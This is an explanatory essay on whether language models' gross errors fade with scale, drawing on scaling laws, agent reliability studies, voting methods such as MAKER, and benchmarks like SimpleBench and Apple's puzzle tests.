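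The argument starts from the fact that people's thoughts, feelings and surroundings shape what they write, so the patterns in text carry traces of all three. In a talk that March, which Miessler quotes in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, Sutskever described what the network learns as a "compressed, abstract, usable representation". LeCun would already object here, because some of the most basic facts about the world leave hardly any trace in text.

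Sutskever then claims that a good enough predictor must capture those causes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists requires knowing a lot about physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires being able to add. A network could memorise sums instead, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and about 8 million billion pairs of eight-digit numbers. The rule for addition is short and covers them all, so a network with limited capacity does better to learn the rule.

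A critic can accept Sutskever's argument for a perfect predictor but deny that it applies to a real one. A network can learn many tricks that work better than guessing without learning to add. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a network that has learned only this will get the final 5 of 9,795 right. This lowers its loss, the penalty that training reduces, even though it still can't add. The skin-lesion network's use of the ruler was the same sort of trick. Sutskever's argument doesn't show how well a network has to predict before such tricks no longer help.

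Training, which adjusts the weights in small steps, may also fail to find a better solution even if one exists. The arithmetic model that Marcus discussed apparently never learned the rule for long multiplication. Researchers can investigate whether networks form models of the world by looking inside them.

Even a network that understands the causes of text might use that understanding to predict what people would write, even when it is false. "Spanish" was a reasonable prediction for the speaker from Trenton but a bad answer to Marcus's question. Sutskever's solution was to ask the network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. That person wouldn't have to exist, because the network could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. The network would have to generalize very well to do this, and Sutskever later came to think that networks generalize poorly.

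In Patel's autumn 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when told about that one, it apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever suspected that developers choose their reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats everyone, but who will probably have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply somehow" and would not make the mistakes that AI makes.

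This doesn't refute his earlier argument about what good prediction requires, but it suggests that the models of 2025 had achieved their low loss partly by other means. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, but he thought the problem could be solved, because people learn mathematics and programming robustly even though evolution cannot have prepared them for either. Since 2023 he has stopped relying on scale to remove the errors, but he still expects that something will remove them.

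### Why rare skills come last

Scaling laws give a more mathematical reason to expect errors to become rarer. They describe how a model's average loss falls regularly as developers increase its parameters, data or computation. For parameters, the law has roughly the form *L* = *c* × *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in *N* therefore reduces the loss by the same percentage.

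Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation that assumes predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful much more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If the usefulness of quanta falls off as a power of their rank, the loss will follow a power law too.

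To see what this implies for errors, suppose that each question needs exactly one skill. Half of all questions need the most common skill, a sixth need the second, a twelfth need the third, and a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) needs the skill at rank *k*. These shares add up to 1. A model that has learned the *n* most common skills fails on exactly 1/(*n* + 1) of the questions. With 9 skills it fails on one question in ten, with 99 on one in a hundred, and with 999,999 on one in a million. Each larger model fails less often, but none stops failing, because there is always another skill to learn.

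As in Alexander's cycle, each model answers everything its predecessor answered and many questions its predecessor failed, so a critic who wants a new failure has to look among rarer questions. But rare questions aren't necessarily hard. The order in which models learn skills depends on how often each skill helps predict text, and people seldom write down what everyone knows. A model may therefore learn a fact about cups and tables later than a theorem that appears in a thousand textbooks. On this account, a model could make gross errors because it lacked very ordinary knowledge, and it would stop making them as it grew, but only after learning many things that most people find difficult.

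How fast the errors disappear depends on the exponent α. In the invented example α is about 1, so ten times as many skills leave a tenth of the failures. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for the loss of six language models in the Pythia family. At that rate, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by only 17%, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many. But errors on obvious questions could fall much faster than the average loss, because much of that loss comes from words nobody could predict, such as the name of a character who has just entered a story.

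The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues first tested it on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve each one, a network had to work out whether three particular places in a string of 100 zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, they found that predictions of some words improved abruptly at a certain model size, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

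Later papers keep the general idea but revisit the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training, and proposes a model in which learning one skill clears the way for the next. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn simple tasks before the composite tasks they belong to. If a model can combine skills it already has, it doesn't need to see every rare kind of question in training, so the long tail shrinks faster than in the invented example.

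A shortage of data or money may slow progress again. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a version of the theory in which a model's size and the amount of distinct text it trains on together limit how many skills it learns, so a bigger model gains less when there is little new text to train it on. Each further reduction in loss also takes a multiple of the previous effort, so progress depends on continued funding. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a leading model rises about fivefold a year, and compares this to supersonic passenger flight, which worked but cost too much to be worth it. Errors could therefore stop falling for reasons unrelated to understanding.

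### Fable 5.2 and its faults

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who has written about AI's "jagged frontier" for years, thinks simple errors have largely stopped being the issue. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he called the best models of spring 2025 a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to tell where they worked. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Mollick now defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer.) In November 2026, he used the same label for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), but wrote that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

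Mollick had given Fable some demanding jobs. One was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, though he could find no public instructions for doing so. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. Another job was to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable produced a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

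The faults Mollick did find were in taste and judgement. He asked for something fun and engaging, and Fable's first version was an accurate but joyless course website with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game that involved ringing bells. When asked to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it "did not notice any of these problems itself". Mollick wasn't sure whether the cause was the model's taste or his own instructions.

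Few of these would count as gross errors, though the bells perhaps come closer. Plenty of competent people have designed a dull course website, and a good student might well interpret a poem without looking up the teacher's opinion. All of these are a different class of mistake from three trophies that add up to five, and they fit Alexander's expectation well.

Mollick's test was small, though. He tried a few tasks he chose himself and did not search for the silly questions that Marcus and Davis specialise in. An error that occurs once in a thousand questions would probably not have appeared, and other AI systems may miss the same things as Fable. Mollick had access before the launch, but in Topol and Mollick's *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), Topol says that Mollick takes no funding from AI companies. Repeating such tests is expensive. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Downes found the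 demonstration convincing but could not afford to try any of it himself.

### An endless supply of new failures

Marcus granted in 2022 that Alexander's argument was true as far as it went, but objected that he had predicted the same cycle. If models have no real grasp of the world and only match ever longer patterns, each new model will get the old examples right and fail on new ones. Someone who believes that understanding grows by degrees expects this too, so we can't tell which view is right just from the fact that critics keep finding new failures.

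Critics can fairly keep changing their examples. Nobody has a complete list of what a mind must be able to do, so a critic can only point to whatever is still missing. Changing examples would be a problem only if the critic had claimed that AI would never succeed at a particular task.

Alexander answers that the objectors' new tasks are "slightly less trivial" than the old ones. If the tasks get harder every time, the critics will eventually be left with tasks that people fail as well. The published complaints have moved a long way in that direction, from GPT-2's trophies to the bathing suit to the joyless website. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) measured six models against professionals and found that none met the standard the research group Epoch AI set for its own employees.

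But published complaints are a biased sample. People write about whatever seems most interesting in a new model, and once a model can do professional work, they test it on professional work. Trivial failures could persist at a low rate without anyone reporting them. To find out, critics would have to search equally hard for equally trivial failures in each generation and record how long it took to find them. Davis needed one question to get GPT-3 to say that a dead cow would come back to life. If he needed a thousand questions to get an equally bad answer from a current model, Alexander would have good reason to say that progress was removing such errors, though Marcus could still point out that they hadn't disappeared.

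## The case that reliability is a separate engineering problem

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent defenders of the view that gross errors become rarer when engineers work on them directly, as engineers have long done with aircraft and nuclear reactors. On this view, the errors won't vanish just because models become more capable, but they aren't a permanent limit either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026), which both co-wrote, divides reliability into consistency (getting the same result when repeating a task), robustness (coping when the wording or the tools change), predictability (being less confident when failure is more likely) and safety (keeping the damage from failures small).

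They argue that none of these depends on raw capability. A pocket calculator, for example, is highly reliable but can do very little. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic actions of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. In their tests of 15 models, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and that his team had got through perhaps two or three in five years. If he is right, each unit of work cuts the error rate to a tenth of what it was, so the rate never reaches zero but can keep falling towards it. Marcus would be right that this kind of error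 persists, but enough work could make it as rare as anyone wanted. This is a rule of thumb from one product, though, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his own team had gained.

### Small errors over many steps

Extra nines of reliability matter most to agents, because an agent's errors compound. If an agent goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and cannot recover, it completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It therefore completes a task of about 0.69/*e* steps half the time.

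| Error rate per step | Chance of 100 clean steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% on single questions gains less than one percentage point, but it can now do tasks ten times as long. But the last column shows that a task the agent must complete properly 99 times out of 100 can be only about 1/69 as long as one it completes half the time.

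LeCun uses the same formula to argue that language models cannot be fixed. In posts reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he lets *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the "tree" of correct answers. The chance that an answer is correct then shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens. Training can make *e* smaller, he wrote, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". His solution is to replace auto-regressive models, which produce each token from the ones before, with models that don't work this way. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

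Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Reasoning models can recover from some errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model working through a problem can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) puts most of the risk at a few key tokens, which would make the *n* in LeCun's formula much smaller than the length of the answer.

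An agent that can repair its own errors is much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Agents do not always recover that well. *MASIF* (2026) catalogues local errors in teams of AI agents. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error repaired it in the same turn or the next, and in some others the team avoided the consequences by luck.

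The assumption that errors are independent also fails, but sometimes in a way that strengthens LeCun's argument. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best model in this test had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Reasoning models did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier total was wrong.

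When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time. If the error rate is constant, that works out to roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432 numbers. Both models are from 2025, and the task is far simpler than real work.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> fits badly even on repetitive tasks such as long addition and reversing a list, where one would expect it to fit best. They think that tiny inaccuracies build up in the part of the network that picks out relevant earlier text and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. On this account, accuracy stays near 100% up to some length and then falls, but more slowly than an exponential. Their formula fitted three models well on most of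 eight tasks, though it failed completely in one case. If they are right, a model that gets a very long sum wrong may still have learned how to add.

So LeCun's formula describes a system that can't correct its errors, and nobody has to build one. A writer who could never correct a line would have to err less than once in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting through the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof. Claude didn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejected its faulty steps.

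### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, looked for compounding in more realistic work. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software, and recorded how long each task took a human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple model explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing for every minute a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. If the task is twice as long, the chance falls to 25%.

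METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 59-minute tasks half the time. Ord's model implies that it could do 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, and METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit between his model and METR's estimates as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model. In this curve, the chance of success at length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>), where *k* = 1 means a constant risk and *k* below 1 means a falling one. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord put *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower risk throughout the task, but their *k* had hardly changed.

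Compared with a constant risk of failure, a falling risk makes an agent more reliable on long tasks but less reliable on short ones. For example, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes if its risk were constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if *k* = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives much longer times for 99% reliability, so Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain".

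Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that such curves can't show how the risk changes within a task. Some tasks are riskier than others of the same length, and averaging over them can produce Hamilton's curve even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, but those in METR's data gave no clear sign of a falling risk, and even that finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

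Zhao also cites a finding that an agent's repeated attempts at the same METR task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again, which limits what engineers can gain from retries.

### A million moves without a mistake

The usual way to use repeated attempts is to take a majority vote. If three systems each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, because exactly two err 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three err 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than using one system.

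*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how far voting can go when errors are nearly independent. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone that made one error in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. For each move, a system called MAKER repeatedly called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, until one answer led by three votes. Each call included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. MAKER also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning. It solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

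The mathematics comes from gambler's ruin, a problem about a gambler who keeps betting until he has won a set amount or lost all his money. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). With *p* = 99% and a required lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, which isn't quite good enough here. With a lead of four, it goes wrong about once in a hundred million. Because each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

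These nines take far less work than Karpathy's, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well because each move is small and has one right answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one.

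In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which the method breaks down. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The models got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. If a model chooses the wrong move 60% of the time, the right move is the first to reach a three-vote lead only 23% of the time, and requiring a bigger lead lowers that chance further. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with 16 pieces a side but in none with 15, even though that version is shorter.

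Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, so that the trouble caused by a bad move would be visible. GPT-5.2 then solved both sizes every time. It could find the difficult moves, but not by considering them one at a time.

### When the voters agree on the wrong answer

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models stumble on different moves, which suggests using a mixture of models. Evidence from other tasks is less promising. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

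In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting can't identify which model that is.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains why adding voters soon stops helping. If the average correlation between two voters is ρ, then *N* voters carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen voters are equivalent to about four independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above five.

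Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written by 27 people who did not communicate. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

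Voting was still useful because it cut average failures by about two-thirds, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The average would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently, so correlation greatly limited the benefit. Voting has also become cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* versions used to cost about *N* times as much as one, which mostly confined the method to safety-critical work until language models made programs cheap to write.

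### What checking costs

An engineer who can recognise a bad answer can check for it directly instead of taking a vote. The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as one that stops an agent from deleting a database until a human approves. This works even if the model understands very little. But someone has to foresee the error to write the rule, and a strict rule will also block some legitimate work.

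Tests can catch errors that nobody foresaw, but they are bad at finding rare ones. Every program in Ron and colleagues' experiment had first passed 200 random tests. A program that fails on 387 inputs in a million will pass that many tests about 93% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system meets this target, engineers would need about three billion hours without such an error, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practicable amount of testing can establish reliability at this level. Engineers also can't establish it by multiplying together the failure rates of several programs, because that assumes the programs fail independently, which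 can't be tested at this level either.

A second model can do some of the checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors in a mathematical solution and another judges whether each is real. The designers split the work partly because models that fail to find an error can often correct it once someone points it out. This takes extra computation, and a checker prone to the same error as the first model will probably approve the mistake.

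People are the most flexible checkers and usually the most expensive. If a model errs once in 1,000 answers and a person spends two minutes checking each, finding one error takes about 33 hours on average, and few people stay alert for that long. Each tenfold drop in the error rate makes the search ten times longer. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking.

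### What is left over

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what a correct result looks like, and some gross errors occur because nobody did. The lawyer's bathing suit would pass a check that the outfit was clean and available. Mollick's joyless course website would have passed any test of its facts. Voting among similar models doesn't help if they would all make the same choice. A check that runs after an agent has sent an email or a payment may also be too late.

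Another gap concerns tasks that nobody knows how to divide. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be broken into steps small enough for a model to get right. They report promising early results from having agents divide up long multiplications themselves, but people already know how to break up multiplication.

A sceptic can reply that in many of these successes, people supplied the understanding. Researchers wrote the Tower of Hanoi strategy and decided what counted as a step. Marcus made a similar point about how much the Riemann proof owed to Lean and its library. Checkers Jumping also partly fits the sceptics' view, because voting removed the random slips but not the moves that the model consistently got wrong. But the same model got those moves right when it looked further ahead, so a change of procedure could supply what it lacked.

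Those who expect progress to remove the errors can answer that models are taking over the engineering. Reasoning models increasingly look ahead and check earlier work without being prompted. In Sinha and colleagues' running totals, larger models also stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although every model had the plan and the knowledge it needed. That is a good reason to doubt that reliability and capability are as separate in practice as they are in Rabanser and colleagues' definitions. Kim and colleagues' results complicate this answer, because if better models make fewer errors but share more of them, the remaining errors will be harder to remove by majority vote among models.

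## Do known failures disappear, or do new ones replace them?

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis have kept one of the longest public records of simple questions that language models get wrong. Since 2020, users have put many of those questions to later models, and researchers have written new tests for particular weaknesses. Scores on most of these tests have risen a great deal. But people who recheck an old failure usually repeat the published question, and a model can answer that correctly while still failing new questions of the same kind more often than a competent person would.

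### The questions that beat GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2022 Scott Alexander quoted fifteen of Marcus's prompts, nine that GPT-2 had completed absurdly and six that the original GPT-3 had got wrong. The newer GPT-3 of that year got between nine and eleven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a user gave it all fifteen, asking only for short answers, and it got every one right. The failures on both lists were therefore resolved in just over three years, if "resolved" means that a later model gets the published examples right.

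Marcus had warned against testing a model on well-known examples, because they are almost certainly in its training data. The worry is fair, but most of what people had written about these prompts reproduced the wrong answers, so a model that merely repeated its training data might well have counted five trophies again. OpenAI could also have paid people to write correct answers, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. The user reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 did just as well, which is a better test but a very small one. GPT-4 could pass the published questions, but in the same year it failed a new question about whether Mable, who died at 11 PM, was alive at noon.

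Davis's objection about backsliding applies here too, because all fifteen prompts were known failures. Suppose a new model fixes 60 of the 70 outright failures that Davis and Marcus recorded for GPT-3 but gets 7 of the 71 questions that GPT-3 answered correctly wrong. That would be a large net gain, but a tester who reran only the failures would miss the seven new errors.

Some failures disappear from the best models while ordinary users still encounter them. In early 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of the US states with their populations, areas and incomes, and it left several states out. Another user made the same request to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and got all fifty. o1 also correctly counted the vowels in each state's name, a task much like one that Marcus had set for the Canadian provinces. The failure Marcus described was real, but it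 wasn't evidence of what the leading models of the time couldn't do.

### Five pictures

Alexander's bet with a reader called Vitor was about composition, an image generator's ability to put the right parts together in the right relations. In June 2022 they settled on five prompts, such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image generator given ten tries at each prompt got every detail right at least once for at least three of the five.

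*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 4o succeeded in June 2025 on five image prompts that had defeated at least four earlier systems. DALL-E 2 failed in 2022. That September, Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had won him the bet, but an independent evaluation found that its pictures did not meet the terms. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in January 2024.

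The bet's terms required little reliability. If a generator draws a scene correctly only one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It would then have about a 77% chance of winning a bet that required success on at least three of five scenes. A win therefore shows that a generator can compose such scenes, but not that it usually does.

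Marcus thought the bet was bad because developers can always add training data to fix a specific, known problem. He found new failures in GPT-4o within minutes. In one prompt, he asked for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. The model also misread its own picture when he asked it to find the mistakes.

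Long prompts are harder because each added detail is another chance for error. If a generator gets each detail right 95% of the time, it will get all five details in a picture right 77% of the time, but all twelve only 54% of the time. Alexander admitted that very complex prompts still caused trouble, and suggested that the models had something like a limited working memory. Complexity explains some of Marcus's failures, but perhaps not the extra arm or the stray wheel. People nearly always have two arms and bicycles nearly always have wheels, so these look like the errors of a system that falls back on what it has seen most often.

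Marcus granted that GPT-4o was "markedly better" than DALL-E 2. When asked for a nightclub scene, GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, much like the scenes in the bet. By mid-2025, it could handle the published prompts and some new ones of similar difficulty, but not stranger ones. Marcus predicted that failures obvious to a teenager would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which is about a year away.

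### Small kiwis and melting ice

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is one of the best-known tests for missing reasoning. The researchers added irrelevant remarks to school word problems, such as a note that five of Oliver's kiwis were smaller. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% for the worst-affected model. For o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it fell by 17.5%, which is much less but still a lot for a change that should have had no effect.

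The study, which Mitchell cites in The Yale Review, tested models from 2024, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 would do. Its questions, like Alexander's Trenton example, could also mislead a sensible reader. School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a pupil might subtract the small kiwis, assuming the teacher wanted something done with them. A test of reasoning should avoid such questions.

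SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. In one sample question, someone drops ice cubes into a pan while frying an egg: four in the first minute, five in the second, some in the third and none in the fourth, for an average of five a minute. The test-taker has to work out how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The arithmetic gives 20 cubes altogether and 11 in the third minute, and both numbers are among the options. The correct answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot frying pan.

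The human average on SimpleBench is 83.7%. When o1-preview was the newest model on the leaderboard, it scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9%, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro then reached 86.6% and 86.5%, according to the website Tabbit.

That human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance could move the average by about five percentage points either way. The best models have therefore caught up with these nine people and may have passed them, but a three-point lead is too small to be sure.

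The human score also shows that SimpleBench doesn't strictly measure gross errors, which are errors a competent person would almost never make. Ordinary people miss about one question in six, so many of the questions are ones that a competent person could get wrong. Fable 5.1 misses about 13% of the questions, but the published averages don't show whether people miss the same ones. If they mostly do, the model has no special weakness here, but if its misses include several questions that all nine people got right, it still makes gross errors.

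SimpleBench may also show the backsliding that worried Davis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 45.8%, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 scores just 45.8% on SimpleBench while Gemini 3 Pro leads*. The older GPT-5, on its high setting, had scored 56.7%. Part of the difference may come from how long each model reasoned. Someone who moved to the newer model for its better mathematics could still have got worse answers to simple questions about things like ice cubes.

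New trick questions also continue to appear. One that spread widely online in early 2026 was whether a person who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several leading chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Alexander had expected the critics' examples to become less trivial each time, but this one is as trivial as anything Marcus asked GPT-2. It is probably no longer a useful test, because so many people have since written the right answer online.

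### Apple's puzzles

Apple's second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make steadily larger: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, a river-crossing puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest versions. Reasoning models did better on the medium-sized ones, but neither type solved any puzzles beyond a certain size.

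As the puzzles approached the size at which reasoning models failed, the models started to produce less reasoning, although they had room for more. And when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, which a person would need only patience to follow, the models still failed at about the same size.

Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as a co-author. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections hold up. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move, writing them out takes over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce in one answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, the models did well.

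The limit on length doesn't explain everything, because the models were already failing with ten discs, which takes only 1,023 moves. Compounding errors may explain much of that, since a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has about a 36% chance of making 1,023 of them without a mistake. But compounding can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong within about five moves in the river crossing, when it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers suggested that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings. If so, the model depended on having seen the puzzle before, as the sceptics would expect.

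Later work overcame some of these failures by changing the procedure. MAKER used voting on the Tower of Hanoi, and Pushkin and Abbé used lookahead on Checkers Jumping. These results show that Apple's researchers had not found a puzzle size beyond which language models are useless, but they don't show that a model working alone can now complete a long puzzle.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

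Error rates usually fall, but not always. In 2022 researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and eleven entries won. In one, the model has to complete a well-known saying with an unusual ending. Asked for a version of "absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy", a larger model is more likely to write "fonder", because it has memorized the saying better. In another, the model has to decide whether someone was right to take a gamble. A gamble with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one even if the person wins, but larger models were more likely to base their answer on the outcome.

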